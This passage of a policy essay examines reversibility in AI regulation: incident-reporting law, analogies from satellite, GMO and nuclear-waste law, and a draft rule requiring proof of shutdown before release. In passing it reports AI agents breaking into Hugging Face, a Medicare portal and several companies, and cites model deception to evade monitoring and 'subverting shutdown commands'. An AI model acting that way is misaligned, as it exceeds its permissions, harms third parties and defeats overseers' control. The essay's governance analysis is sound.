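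An appendix to the Code lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the characteristics that can contribute to a risk being systemic. Developers consider these characteristics when identifying risks in advance, and a risk can be systemic without being hard to reverse. The Act's preamble also associates systemic risk with "disruptions of critical sectors", without requiring them to be irreversible. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* contrasts this broad description with the narrower definition of a serious incident. A developer may therefore have to plan for a blackout that engineers could repair in a day, but not have to report such a blackout if it happened.

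In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them with SB 53, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
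- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these mentions irreversibility. Developers do not have to report leaked model weights until someone is hurt. The definition is much better on deception, which developers must report even if it has harmed no one.

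New York's RAISE Act and a new Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta write that these laws shorten the reporting deadline from California's usual 15 days to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the theft or accidental release of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would have required a report while there might still have been time to limit how far the copies spread.

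The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers do not use irreversibility either. Of these texts, only the AI Act and the part of the Code that repeats its phrase use irreversibility to limit which incidents are reported.

### Should companies have to report disruptions that engineers can repair?

The best argument for keeping the word "irreversible" is that authorities can read only a limited number of reports. AI systems fail often, and the draft guidance lists "temporary system downtime" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions. According to the guidance, authorities would receive many reports that required no action if there were no filter. This is a real concern where national authorities are short of staff or have not yet been set up. Two days is also a very short deadline for a company handling an emergency, so it makes sense to reserve it for the worst cases. And infrastructure operators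 already have to report severe outages under cybersecurity law.

But the draft's first stated purpose for reporting is an "early warning system" that helps authorities find harmful patterns. A category that excludes every repaired disruption is badly suited to that. Reports under cybersecurity law only partly fill the gap, because they come from the operator, who is less likely than the provider to know that an AI system caused the outage or that the same system is running elsewhere.

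Authorities can learn a lot from incidents that cause little lasting damage, as events in 2026 show. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences of the Hugging Face break-in were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Fischer and Presta conclude that no such incident has clearly met the American states' definition.

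Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in met the EU definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta consider it arguably outside Article 3(49), because it caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, did not report that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or used a German-language website as an improvised forum. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit weaknesses there. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty fairly narrowly.

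The agents in these cases do not seem to have disrupted critical infrastructure, so the word "irreversible" was not the main obstacle. It would matter if agents shut down a hospital network for a day before staff restored it. The developer could argue that the disruption was reversible and that, if no patient was seriously harmed, there was nothing to report under the infrastructure category. The Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches would suggest otherwise, but the developer could reply that they are not binding.

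Lawmakers could keep most of the filter's benefit and still get the warnings by deleting "irreversible" from Article 3(49) but keeping it as the condition for the two-day deadline. At present, the word determines both whether a provider must report a disruption and how quickly. After the change, a provider would have 15 days to report a serious disruption that had been repaired, as it does for serious damage to property. The Commission would then need a stricter test for "serious" than disruption of social and economic activities. It could use NIS2's "severe operational disruption", which infrastructure operators already have to apply. Authorities would receive more reports, but large outages caused by AI systems are rare and important enough to justify reading them.

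### Irreversible harm and irreversible release

Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore what was lost, and a release is irreversible when nobody can get back all the copies of a model. Either can happen without the other. If a hosted model destroys a civil registry and its backups, the developer can switch the model off within minutes, but the registry is still gone. The hypothetical developer can't get back every copy of its smaller model, but everyone who downloaded it may be using it harmlessly.

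An irreversible release can make reversible harm harder to deal with. If an attacker uses a hosted model to delete a registry, staff can restore the records while the developer closes the attacker's account. If the attacker has a private copy of the model, staff can restore the records just as easily, but the attacker can use the model to try again.

Backups, spare transformers and staff who can work by hand make harm easier to reverse, and arranging them falls mostly to the organisations using AI. But only the developer can prevent an irreversible release, by deciding not to publish the model. Publishing a model is not in itself a serious incident under Article 3(49). Once a published model has caused one, a report can at most influence the decision about the next release.

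## Laws outside AI that require a way back before permission is given

Incident reports come after a release, but some older laws address irreversible decisions earlier, when someone applies for permission. Examples include laws on large government projects, satellites, genetically modified organisms and nuclear waste. Their requirements differ greatly.

A disclosure rule requires applicants to state what they could not undo. A planning rule requires them to explain how they would undo what they had done, and a proof rule requires them to show that the method works. The requirement for a statement on shutdown ability, which California dropped from SB 53, would have been a disclosure rule.

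### US environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires the responsible official at a US federal agency to write a detailed statement before the agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a dam. The current text, in a copy from the Department of Energy (2025), requires the statement to cover any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources". The official must also consult other affected agencies and make the statement public, according to ACUS's *National Environmental Policy Act*, a page from a US government sourcebook.

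The US National Environmental Policy Act does not require an agency to keep a project reversible, so it sets no period during which reversal must remain possible and makes nobody pay for it. An agency can state that a dam would permanently flood a valley and then approve the dam. If its environmental impact statement leaves out the flooding, opponents can sue and a court can make the agency redo the statement. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act does not prohibit an agency from making an unwise decision if the decision is informed.

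The National Environmental Policy Act's requirement that agencies report "irreversible and irretrievable" commitments of resources has sometimes affected what agencies do. In Conner v. Burford (1988), which concerned oil and gas leases in Montana's national forests, a federal appeals court held that the government had to complete an environmental impact statement before selling leases that gave up its right to forbid drilling. It did not need one to sell leases that kept that right, because it had not yet committed itself. The ruling gave officials a practical reason to keep the right.

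Congress narrowed the clause in 2023. The earlier wording, preserved in a note to the U.S. Code, covered commitments of any resources. Mondaq's *NEPA amendments aim to streamline environmental review* points out that an agency now has to identify only commitments of federal resources. The loss of a privately owned forest to a federally approved pipeline may therefore no longer count, although the agency's statement must still cover unavoidable environmental harm.

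### Satellites

Commercial satellites use radio frequencies, so their operators need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Rules adopted by the FCC (2004) require operators to submit a plan for limiting space debris with their applications. Operators of foreign-licensed satellites must do the same to gain access to the US market. In a checklist for small satellites, the FCC asks whether the design includes a propulsion system and what that system needs to work reliably.

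Operators dispose of many low-orbit satellites by letting them fall into the atmosphere and burn up. The FCC (2024) put into effect a rule requiring operators who use this method below 2,000 kilometres to complete disposal within five years of the mission's end. The older guideline allowed 25 years and was not binding. According to the FCC, NASA had proposed it in the 1990s as a compromise between reducing debris and limiting fuel costs.

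The operator pays for disposal, mainly by carrying extra fuel or choosing a lower orbit. The FCC (2020) asked for comments on performance bonds, which an operator would forfeit if disposal failed. It does not appear to have adopted them by 2024, when one of its orders mentioned them as one subject of that consultation.

If disposal fails, the FCC can penalise the operator, but usually nobody can retrieve the satellite. In 2023 Dish Network agreed to pay $150,000 after one of its television satellites ran short of fuel and stopped well below its planned disposal orbit. The FCC showed that it would enforce disposal plans, but the sum was small for a company of Dish's size and the satellite stayed in the lower orbit.

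The paperwork is light. The FCC (2024) expected 28 responses under its debris rules, each taking 4 to 15 hours, or at most 420 hours in total. It is too early to judge the five-year limit, because a satellite that ended its mission in 2024 has until 2029 to come down.

The FAA, which licenses launches, has proposed a debris-removal rule for rocket stages. Before each launch above 150 kilometres, the operator would have to submit physical evidence, test results and analyses showing how it would remove debris.

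### Genetically modified organisms

Of the four laws, the EU's law on genetically modified organisms addresses the problem most like that of published weights. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) notes that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and that the effects of releasing them "may be irreversible".

Anyone who wants to release such an organism for research must first apply to a national authority. The application includes an environmental risk assessment, a monitoring plan, and an explanation of how the applicant would control the organism and respond to an emergency. For organisms other than higher plants, the emergency plan must cover unexpected spread, including how to decontaminate the affected area, for example by eradicating the organism. For higher plants, the group that includes crops, the application need only describe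 "any emergency plans". The release cannot begin without the authority's written consent. The authority has 90 days to answer, not counting time spent waiting for information or consulting the public.

The directive's preamble also sets out a "step by step" principle. Applicants may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only if the results of earlier steps indicate that the next one is safe. An organism needs satisfactory field tests before an authority can consider it for the market. A company that wants to sell it then applies again, and other EU countries and the Commission can challenge that application.

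The law sets much weaker requirements for retrieving an organism. The preamble says only that "means should be sought" to make control or retrieval easier in the event of severe risk. Applicants do not have to prove that they could retrieve the organism, and no article sets a period for which retrieval must remain possible. Consent to sell an organism lasts at most ten years before renewal, but its expiry only stops sales and does not remove plants that have already spread.

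If new information suggests a danger, the company must immediately take the measures needed to protect health and the environment. The authority can suspend or end a research release, and a country can provisionally ban the use or sale of an approved product. The company presumably pays for its own measures, but the directive doesn't require it to set money aside. Liability for damage falls under other laws.

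There is little evidence on whether the emergency plans would work, partly because EU farmers grow very few genetically modified crops. Governments have often preferred to avoid the risk. According to EU Monitor, a 2015 amendment lets countries ban or restrict the cultivation of organisms that the EU has already authorised.

### Nuclear waste in France

France has the strictest of these laws. Andra, the state agency for radioactive waste, wants to build a repository called Cigéo about 500 metres underground near Bure, in eastern France. It would take about 83,000 cubic metres of waste, starting in 2050 if the government approves, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026).

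The Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire* (2023) reproduces the two relevant acts. The 2006 act barred the government from licensing a deep repository that did not guarantee reversibility, and left the conditions to a later law. The 2016 act defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Reversibility includes retrieving packages already underground, but only by methods and for a period consistent with the plan for operating and closing the site.

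This definition is loose enough that a future government's ability to change its plans for tunnels Andra had not yet dug would be a form of reversibility, even if packages in the older tunnels were hard to reach. The nuclear critic Laponche (2024), in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ*, recalls that in the early 1980s "reversibility" meant that future generations could reverse the decision to bury the waste and recover it. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale before the 2016 act included the objection that senators had inserted a definition to avoid a real parliamentary debate about it.

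Andra first needs a construction licence from the government, which decides after hearing from the nuclear safety authority, a scientific commission, local authorities and Parliament's science office. Andra must then obtain permission to start operating, which at first covers only a pilot phase. During that phase, Andra must keep every package easy to retrieve and carry out retrieval tests. The government then presents a bill on how reversibility will work from that point, and the safety authority may allow full operation only if the site guarantees reversibility. No other French nuclear installation needs a decision by Parliament to continue once it has a licence, according to Anccli (2025), the association of local nuclear information committees.

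The repository must remain reversible for a period of at least 100 years set in the licence, and only Parliament can authorise permanent closure. Environmental groups argued in court that a century was too short because later generations would be unable to reverse the decision. In *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, accepted that the waste could seriously and lastingly harm the environment, but upheld the law because of safeguards such as the pilot phase and the minimum period.

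The companies that produce the waste, chiefly the electricity company EDF, finance the project. The state's cost estimate has reached €33.36 billion, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026). In a June 2026 report on the Sénat website, Parliament's science office asked for a safety margin in the estimate to cover construction, operation, monitoring and closure, but did not list retrieval.

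If Andra cannot guarantee reversibility after the pilot phase, the safety authority must refuse permission for full operation. The article on reversibility provides no remedy if Andra discovers decades later that it cannot get a package out.

Twenty years after the first act, Cigéo holds no waste, so nobody knows whether retrieval would work there. The science office wrote that putting reversibility into practice seems to pose a feasibility problem. It wants to examine the practical arrangements around 2040, before the pilot phase opens. It also wants Andra to study what would happen if people abandoned the repository while it was still operating.

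Keeping a way back open can also conflict with safety. About 18 percent of the packages contain bitumen, which can burn. Andra expects no fire risk after closure, when the tunnels will contain no oxygen, so keeping them open longer extends the time in which a fire could start. *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), from the safety authority ASNR, found the safety case mature enough for this stage but asked for more evidence on fire, explosions, bitumen waste and the seals.

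The condition has at least kept officials asking about retrieval. A public inquiry in 2026 supported the project but called for stronger parliamentary control over the pilot phase and the reversibility reviews, which the law requires at least every five years. A working group at Anccli wants those reviews to compare Andra's forecasts with its results, which would make the reviews harder to treat as a formality.

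### How strong the four rules are

| Law | Strength | How long a way back must stay open |
|---|---|---|
| US environmental review | Disclosure | No period |
| US satellite licensing | Plan, with a deadline for disposal | Until disposal, which must follow within five years of the mission's end for many low-orbit satellites |
| EU law on modified organisms | Plan for emergencies, with evidence of safety at each step | No period |
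| French nuclear waste law | Plan before construction, proof before full operation | At least 100 years |

Even the French law lets Andra build the repository and bring in the first waste before it has shown that retrieval works on site. This is hard to avoid, because some tests can be done only in the real tunnels. A failed test could leave some waste stuck underground, though the pilot phase limits how much.

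### What carries over to AI

A hosted model resembles waste in the pilot phase because the developer can know where every copy is and, before more customers arrive, can test whether it can stop them all. The test would take minutes or hours, whereas France has planned for its test to take decades.

The comparison fails for users, because retrieving a buried waste package leaves no one without a service. If the hypothetical developer tested its off switch by stopping its large model for a night, the hospital would have no new timetable. The developer would need to test a separate copy of the service, or cut off one group of customers at a time after warning them.

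AI developers could learn from satellite licensing, where operators plan for a satellite's retirement before launch and reserve the resources it will require, such as fuel. A developer could similarly keep an earlier version of its model ready to run and maintain an up-to-date list of the model's copies. But a developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of it, while a satellite operator normally loses control only when something breaks.

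Published weights are more like organisms than waste packages or satellites, because organisms reproduce and people copy models. A model can be harder to contain than a plant, which needs suitable soil and at least a season to spread, while a file can reach another continent in minutes. But a copied model does nothing until somebody runs it, and some users will delete it if asked, which makes containment easier.

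The most useful part of the EU directive for such models is probably its requirement for evidence before each larger release. Its traceability rules are also useful. A company that wants to sell a modified organism must supply information, such as the organism's genetic sequence, that helps authorities identify it and its progeny. A similar method for models would help authorities recognise renamed derivatives, but it would be less reliable because a person who wants to hide a model's origin can keep changing the weights.

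Time-limited consent would work for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off when the consent expires. If the weights have been published, expiry would only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

The developer could comply with a disclosure rule for its smaller open-weight model by stating that it cannot get the copies back. It could comply with a planning rule by promising the few steps it could still take after release, such as deleting its own files. It could not comply with a rule that required proof of retrieval.

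## Could AI law permit release only of models that can be taken back?

As a release condition, proof of retrieval would require a developer to show that it could take a model back before letting anyone outside the company use it. The argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. A released model can cause harm that nobody can repair.
2. Nobody can reliably tell before release which models will cause it.
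3. A developer that can still withdraw a model has a chance to correct the mistake of releasing it.
4. A developer can show before release that it has this ability.
5. The ability is worth more than it costs.

Each premise holds for some models and fails for others, so testing them also helps to decide which models a condition should cover.

### Testing the premises

Few people would dispute the first premise, since nobody can bring back the victims of a biological attack. But it may apply too broadly. Kitchen knives also kill people, and no law requires manufacturers to show that they could retrieve every knife before they start selling them. The premise supports a special rule only for harm on a much larger scale. In a framework for governments published in June, Anthropic (2026) focuses on four such risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research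 that could worsen the other three. It chose them because the potential harm is "severe, difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term.

One objection to the second premise is that tests could identify the dangerous models, so officials could block those and allow the rest, including open-weight models. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that tests will not always settle whether a model is dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, before its launch. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic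 understood that officials believed they had found a way around the safeguards. It considered the finding minor but wrote that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. The tests had either missed something serious or left the developer and the government unable to agree on whether they had.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, connects this kind of uncertainty with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The premise is much weaker for a model no more capable than others that people have used for a year without a disaster, because their record is evidence about the new model.

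Withdrawal may also come too late, which is the main problem with the third premise. If a model has already explained to a terrorist how to make a pathogen, switching it off does not take the explanation back, though it can still prevent a second attack if the developer acts quickly. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June was both fast and reversible. The company received the government's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled both models for all customers that night. The restrictions ended 18 days later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 came back worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

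Withdrawing Fable 5 may not have removed much danger, though. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used one of those. Withdrawing one model does much less good when an equally capable one remains available, and a single open-weight model of that kind remains available permanently.

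The fourth premise is only partly true. A demonstration shows that the off switch worked on one day, with staff ready and a model that did not interfere. A developer should therefore demonstrate a method that does not need the model's cooperation, such as stopping the servers. At most, it can show that it knows where its copies are and can stop all of them, but it cannot show that it could stop a copy stolen later. If the weights are on strangers' computers, it cannot show that it can find or stop every copy.

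### What keeping the option open is worth

Economists have a theory for the fifth premise, which is about costs and benefits. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately showed that a planner who simply averages the likely outcomes will choose an irreversible option, such as building on a wilderness, too often. The average leaves out what the planner may learn later, which is useful only if the planner can still act on it. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping the choice open, or "quasi-option value" in Arrow and Fisher's version.

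Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and people will find out whether it is after a year of use. If it is dangerous and still in circulation in the second year, it does $200 billion of damage. Publishing the weights brings somewhat larger benefits than hosting the model, because more people can use and adapt it. These figures are invented.

| Choice | First year | Second year if safe (90%) | Second year if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
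|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 14 | 50 | −200 | 39 |
| Host the model, with no way to withdraw it | 10 | 40 | −200 | 26 |
| Host the model, and withdraw it if dangerous | 10 | 40 | 0 | 46 |
| Host the model, then publish it if safe | 10 | 50 | 0 | 55 |

Being able to withdraw the model raises the value of hosting it by 20, from 26 to 46. Hosting first and publishing later is worth even more. Compared with publishing immediately, it gives up 4 in the first year but avoids an expected loss of 20. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent. A planner who ignored learning would compare only the first two rows and publish at once.

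The result depends heavily on how often a year of hosting would reveal a danger. If it would do so less than one time in five, publishing immediately becomes the better choice again. It is also better if a comparable open-weight model is already causing the damage, since withdrawing this one would then prevent very little.

The table also leaves out the cost of withdrawal. Anthropic said the model it recalled in June was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", many of whom presumably relied on it for work. If a withdrawal cost $50 billion, the last row would fall from 55 to 50, which is still the best result. False alarms would reduce it further. Because nobody knows the real probabilities, the example illustrates the argument without proving that any particular model should be held back.

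The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this theory to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He rejects the broad precautionary principle, which tells regulators to act against any possible serious harm, because precautions create risks too, so the principle would forbid every course of action. He defends a narrower version, under which regulators should pay a premium to keep their options open when a harm would be irreversible and they can expect to learn more. The size of the premium depends on how bad the harm is and how much flexibility it buys.

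Sunstein also warns that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. If researchers would have found a treatment sooner with a published model, the deaths of patients during the year of waiting are as irreversible as deaths caused by the model's misuse. In the example, waiting costs $4 billion. If it cost more than $20 billion, immediate publication would be better despite the danger. The irreversibility of a release is therefore a reason to compare the losses on both sides carefully, but it does not settle whether to wait.

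### A draft condition

The argument supports a condition that covers few models and lets developers publish weights once they have some experience with the model. A legislature could write the condition roughly as follows.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any smaller model that the developer made from it or trained on its outputs |
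| What the developer must show | It knows where every copy runs, can stop them all without the model's cooperation, and can refuse new users |
| Shutdown drill | An independent evaluator watches the developer stop a full-scale test copy of the service before release, and again every six months while the developer offers the model |
| Time limit | The drill must stop every copy within one hour. The developer may publish the weights after a year of hosting, unless a court extends the period because of evidence of danger |
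| Notice to dependent users | The developer keeps a contact list of businesses that build on the model. It warns them 30 days before a planned withdrawal and immediately in an emergency, and they warn their own customers |
| Exceptions | Models that an evaluator finds no more dangerous than ones already freely available; access for researchers on machines the developer can shut off |
| Review | The agency has 30 days to object to a release. It must then persuade a court within 14 days, or the release goes ahead. The whole law expires after five years unless the legislature renews it |

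Anthropic's framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A financial test would be a mistake in a rule on model release, though it makes sense for expensive reporting duties. A company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them, and a developer's lack of money doesn't make a published copy safer. Dangerous models may also need less computing power in future, according to the framework, so the agency would eventually have to replace the draft's threshold with one based on what a model can do.

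The evaluator should remove the safeguards from a copy of the model and apply the first exception to that copy. Other people will remove the safeguards soon after publication, so an evaluator that tested only the official version would learn little about the one attackers will use.

The one-hour limit applies to the drill and emergencies. An ordinary withdrawal could take longer so that running tasks can finish. Running the drill on a test copy avoids an outage for customers, but the copy must be large enough to include backup sites and the software that moves traffic between data centres, which a small test would miss.

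Officials would still need a separate power to order a shutdown, such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the condition would make it more likely that the developer could obey.

### The hosted model and the published copy

The hypothetical developer's large model used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the condition would cover it. Before selling access, the developer would list every server in the United States and Europe that runs the model and make sure its contracts let it stop those servers. It would then stop the test copy in front of the evaluator. A few engineers and lawyers could do this work, at a small expense compared with the $150 million of computing power.

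Copies on customers' own machines are harder to take back. To install one at a bank, the developer would have to include a remote lock. Critics' security objection to SB 1047 would be serious here, and some banks would reasonably prefer the hosted service.

The company behind the hospital's scheduling tool would go on the developer's contact list and would have to pass warnings on to the hospital. With 30 days' notice of a planned withdrawal, the company could test another model, and the hospital could train someone to write timetables. In an emergency, the hospital would lose its timetable that night. Under the condition, staff would at least get a message telling them why, but the clerks the hospital had let go would not be there to take over.

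The condition could not affect existing copies of the smaller model. If the developer were planning that model's release under the new rule, the requirements would depend on how it was made. The rule would not cover it if the developer had trained it separately, on other data and with little computing power. If it was made from the large model, the evaluator would have to assess it. A model that runs on a single workstation might well be no more dangerous than others that people can already download, in which case the developer could publish it immediately. If it gave attackers substantially more help than those models, the developer would have to host it for a year before publishing it.

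### Would courts allow it?

In the United States, the condition would be easiest to defend for hosted models, because there it regulates how a company runs its servers. Barring someone from publishing a file until officials approve looks more like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which US courts almost always reject. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did when run.

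Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Nobody writes them by hand and hardly anyone can read them, although researchers study them and publish them to share their work. A court that followed Corley would ask whether the condition served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. A one-year delay that left developers free to publish papers and training methods would have a fair chance of being upheld, and a better chance than a permanent ban. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, so developers would have room to challenge the condition.

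The 14-day rule in the draft comes from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the US Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case, instead of leaving the cinema to sue. Under a similar option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could restrict a model only by suing, and an emergency restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, normally entitles a company to know the government's reasons and answer them before it loses something valuable. In an emergency, officials can act first if a hearing follows soon. In June, the government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of its national security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. The draft condition would be much easier to defend because the developer knows the test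 in advance and an evaluator can record whether every copy stopped within an hour. The judgement that a model is "no more dangerous" than others is vaguer, so the agency would have to publish the tests it uses.

Federal law might override the condition if a state adopted it. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that President Trump has urged Congress to supersede state AI rules, while Anthropic wants states to keep their powers until Congress passes a rigorous law on catastrophic risks. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) describes a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released in June by two House members from different parties, that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. California's recommendations of November 2026 face the same risk. Even without a federal statute, a developer could argue that a state was in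 effect regulating releases nationwide, since the developer cannot publish weights everywhere except in California. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

A single EU country probably could not limit release to models that can be taken back, because the AI Act is meant to set the same rules for general-purpose models across the EU market. EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act, and the amendment would have to be proportionate, meaning that it must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. In Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though scientists were unsure of the danger, but it held that regulators need a scientific assessment and cannot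 act on a purely hypothetical risk.

The exception for models no more dangerous than existing ones would help the condition pass that test. A developer would still object that models above the computing threshold are presumed dangerous before anyone has examined them, and could propose a less restrictive measure, such as giving the weights only to vetted companies. The courts usually allow EU lawmakers wide discretion on complex technical questions, so a temporary measure backed by evidence would probably survive.

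### A delay, or a ban on powerful open models?

Nobody could lawfully publish the weights of the most capable models for at least a year, and opponents could fairly call that a ban. Because AI models age quickly, a developer that waited a year might find that nobody wanted its weights any more. Researchers could study the newest models only on machines that the developer could switch off. The exception softens this slightly, because a model is more likely to qualify once it has become ordinary.

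Foreign developers that publish capable models, such as Zhipu in China, are a more serious problem, because they affect the condition's benefits as well as its drawbacks. If only American or European developers had to wait, users would download the foreign models instead, and much of the option value in the example would disappear. A legislature could apply the condition to anyone who distributes covered weights in its territory, including model-sharing sites. That would slow the spread of foreign models among reputable companies, but attackers could still get copies elsewhere. The condition would work much better if the United States and China adopted it together.

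The rule would also favour companies with data centres. A university or small company that wants to give a model away would first have to pay for a year of hosting, perhaps by renting from a cloud company that sells competing models. Few of them spend enough on training to cross the threshold today, but the rule would discourage them from doing so. Governments could host models for developers without their own servers on a public computing cluster like CalCompute, which the first version of California's SB 1047 proposed mainly for research on safe deployment.

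The objection about concentrated control is the hardest to answer. If every powerful model runs on servers that its developer can stop, a few companies and the officials who supervise them can decide who may use AI. Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Such requests may be sensible, but a government could use the same methods against a company it disliked or to keep the best models for itself. Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI in the wrong hands could become "the ultimate tool of autocracy". People who hold their own copies of a model have some protection against that, which a country might find hard to rebuild if it stopped open releases for years.

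Court review and an expiry date reduce but do not eliminate this danger. Permanently requiring that all capable models be recallable would give up too much for an uncertain benefit. A temporary requirement, limited to models clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download, is easier to justify because it delays publication when a mistake would matter most.

### How near current proposals come

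*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines five principles for legislation on the most advanced models. One is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block commercial releases and internal training or use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", provided it followed a defined administrative process. Amodei's plan therefore applies earlier than a release condition, because officials could stop a training run before the model was finished.

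The plan judges a model by its risk, however, and would not require developers to show that they could take it back. If the tests found the risk acceptable, the developer could publish the weights and permanently give up control of them. Amodei's June essay called for regulators to have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed", which assumes that a release can be reversed, as it can when the model is hosted.

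Anthropic's framework comes somewhat closer to permitting only models that can be taken back. Under one of its options, an agency could act if a developer's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards. Open-weight models would be less likely to pass that test, because anyone can remove their safeguards. An evaluator might therefore approve a hosted model and reject an open-weight copy of it, even without a rule about reversibility. In extreme cases, the agency could also require a developer to restrict a model already in use.

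A later Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained in October, would allow blocking only for models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). OpenAI's proposal gives officials less power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in that proposal could not block a deployment at all.

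The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had set rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The department could make a working off switch a condition of approval, though the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not list an off switch among the requirements. The summary does have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as "subverting shutdown commands", which would make an off switch more reliable.

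The bill also deals with copies that developers no longer control. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, with criminal penalties for recklessness as well as intent. The first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, so someone who kept a downloaded model with that trait could be committing a crime. This might persuade many people to delete their copies, though the government would still have to find the others. The ban would also be very disruptive, because the sponsors say that today's models can automate research, which would make products already in use illegal. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the permanent ban but sees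 arguments for a temporary pause and wants an AI agency.

Neither proposal seems likely to become law soon. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposal has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed. Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself. That bill might attract some Republicans, but it might not affect releases at all.

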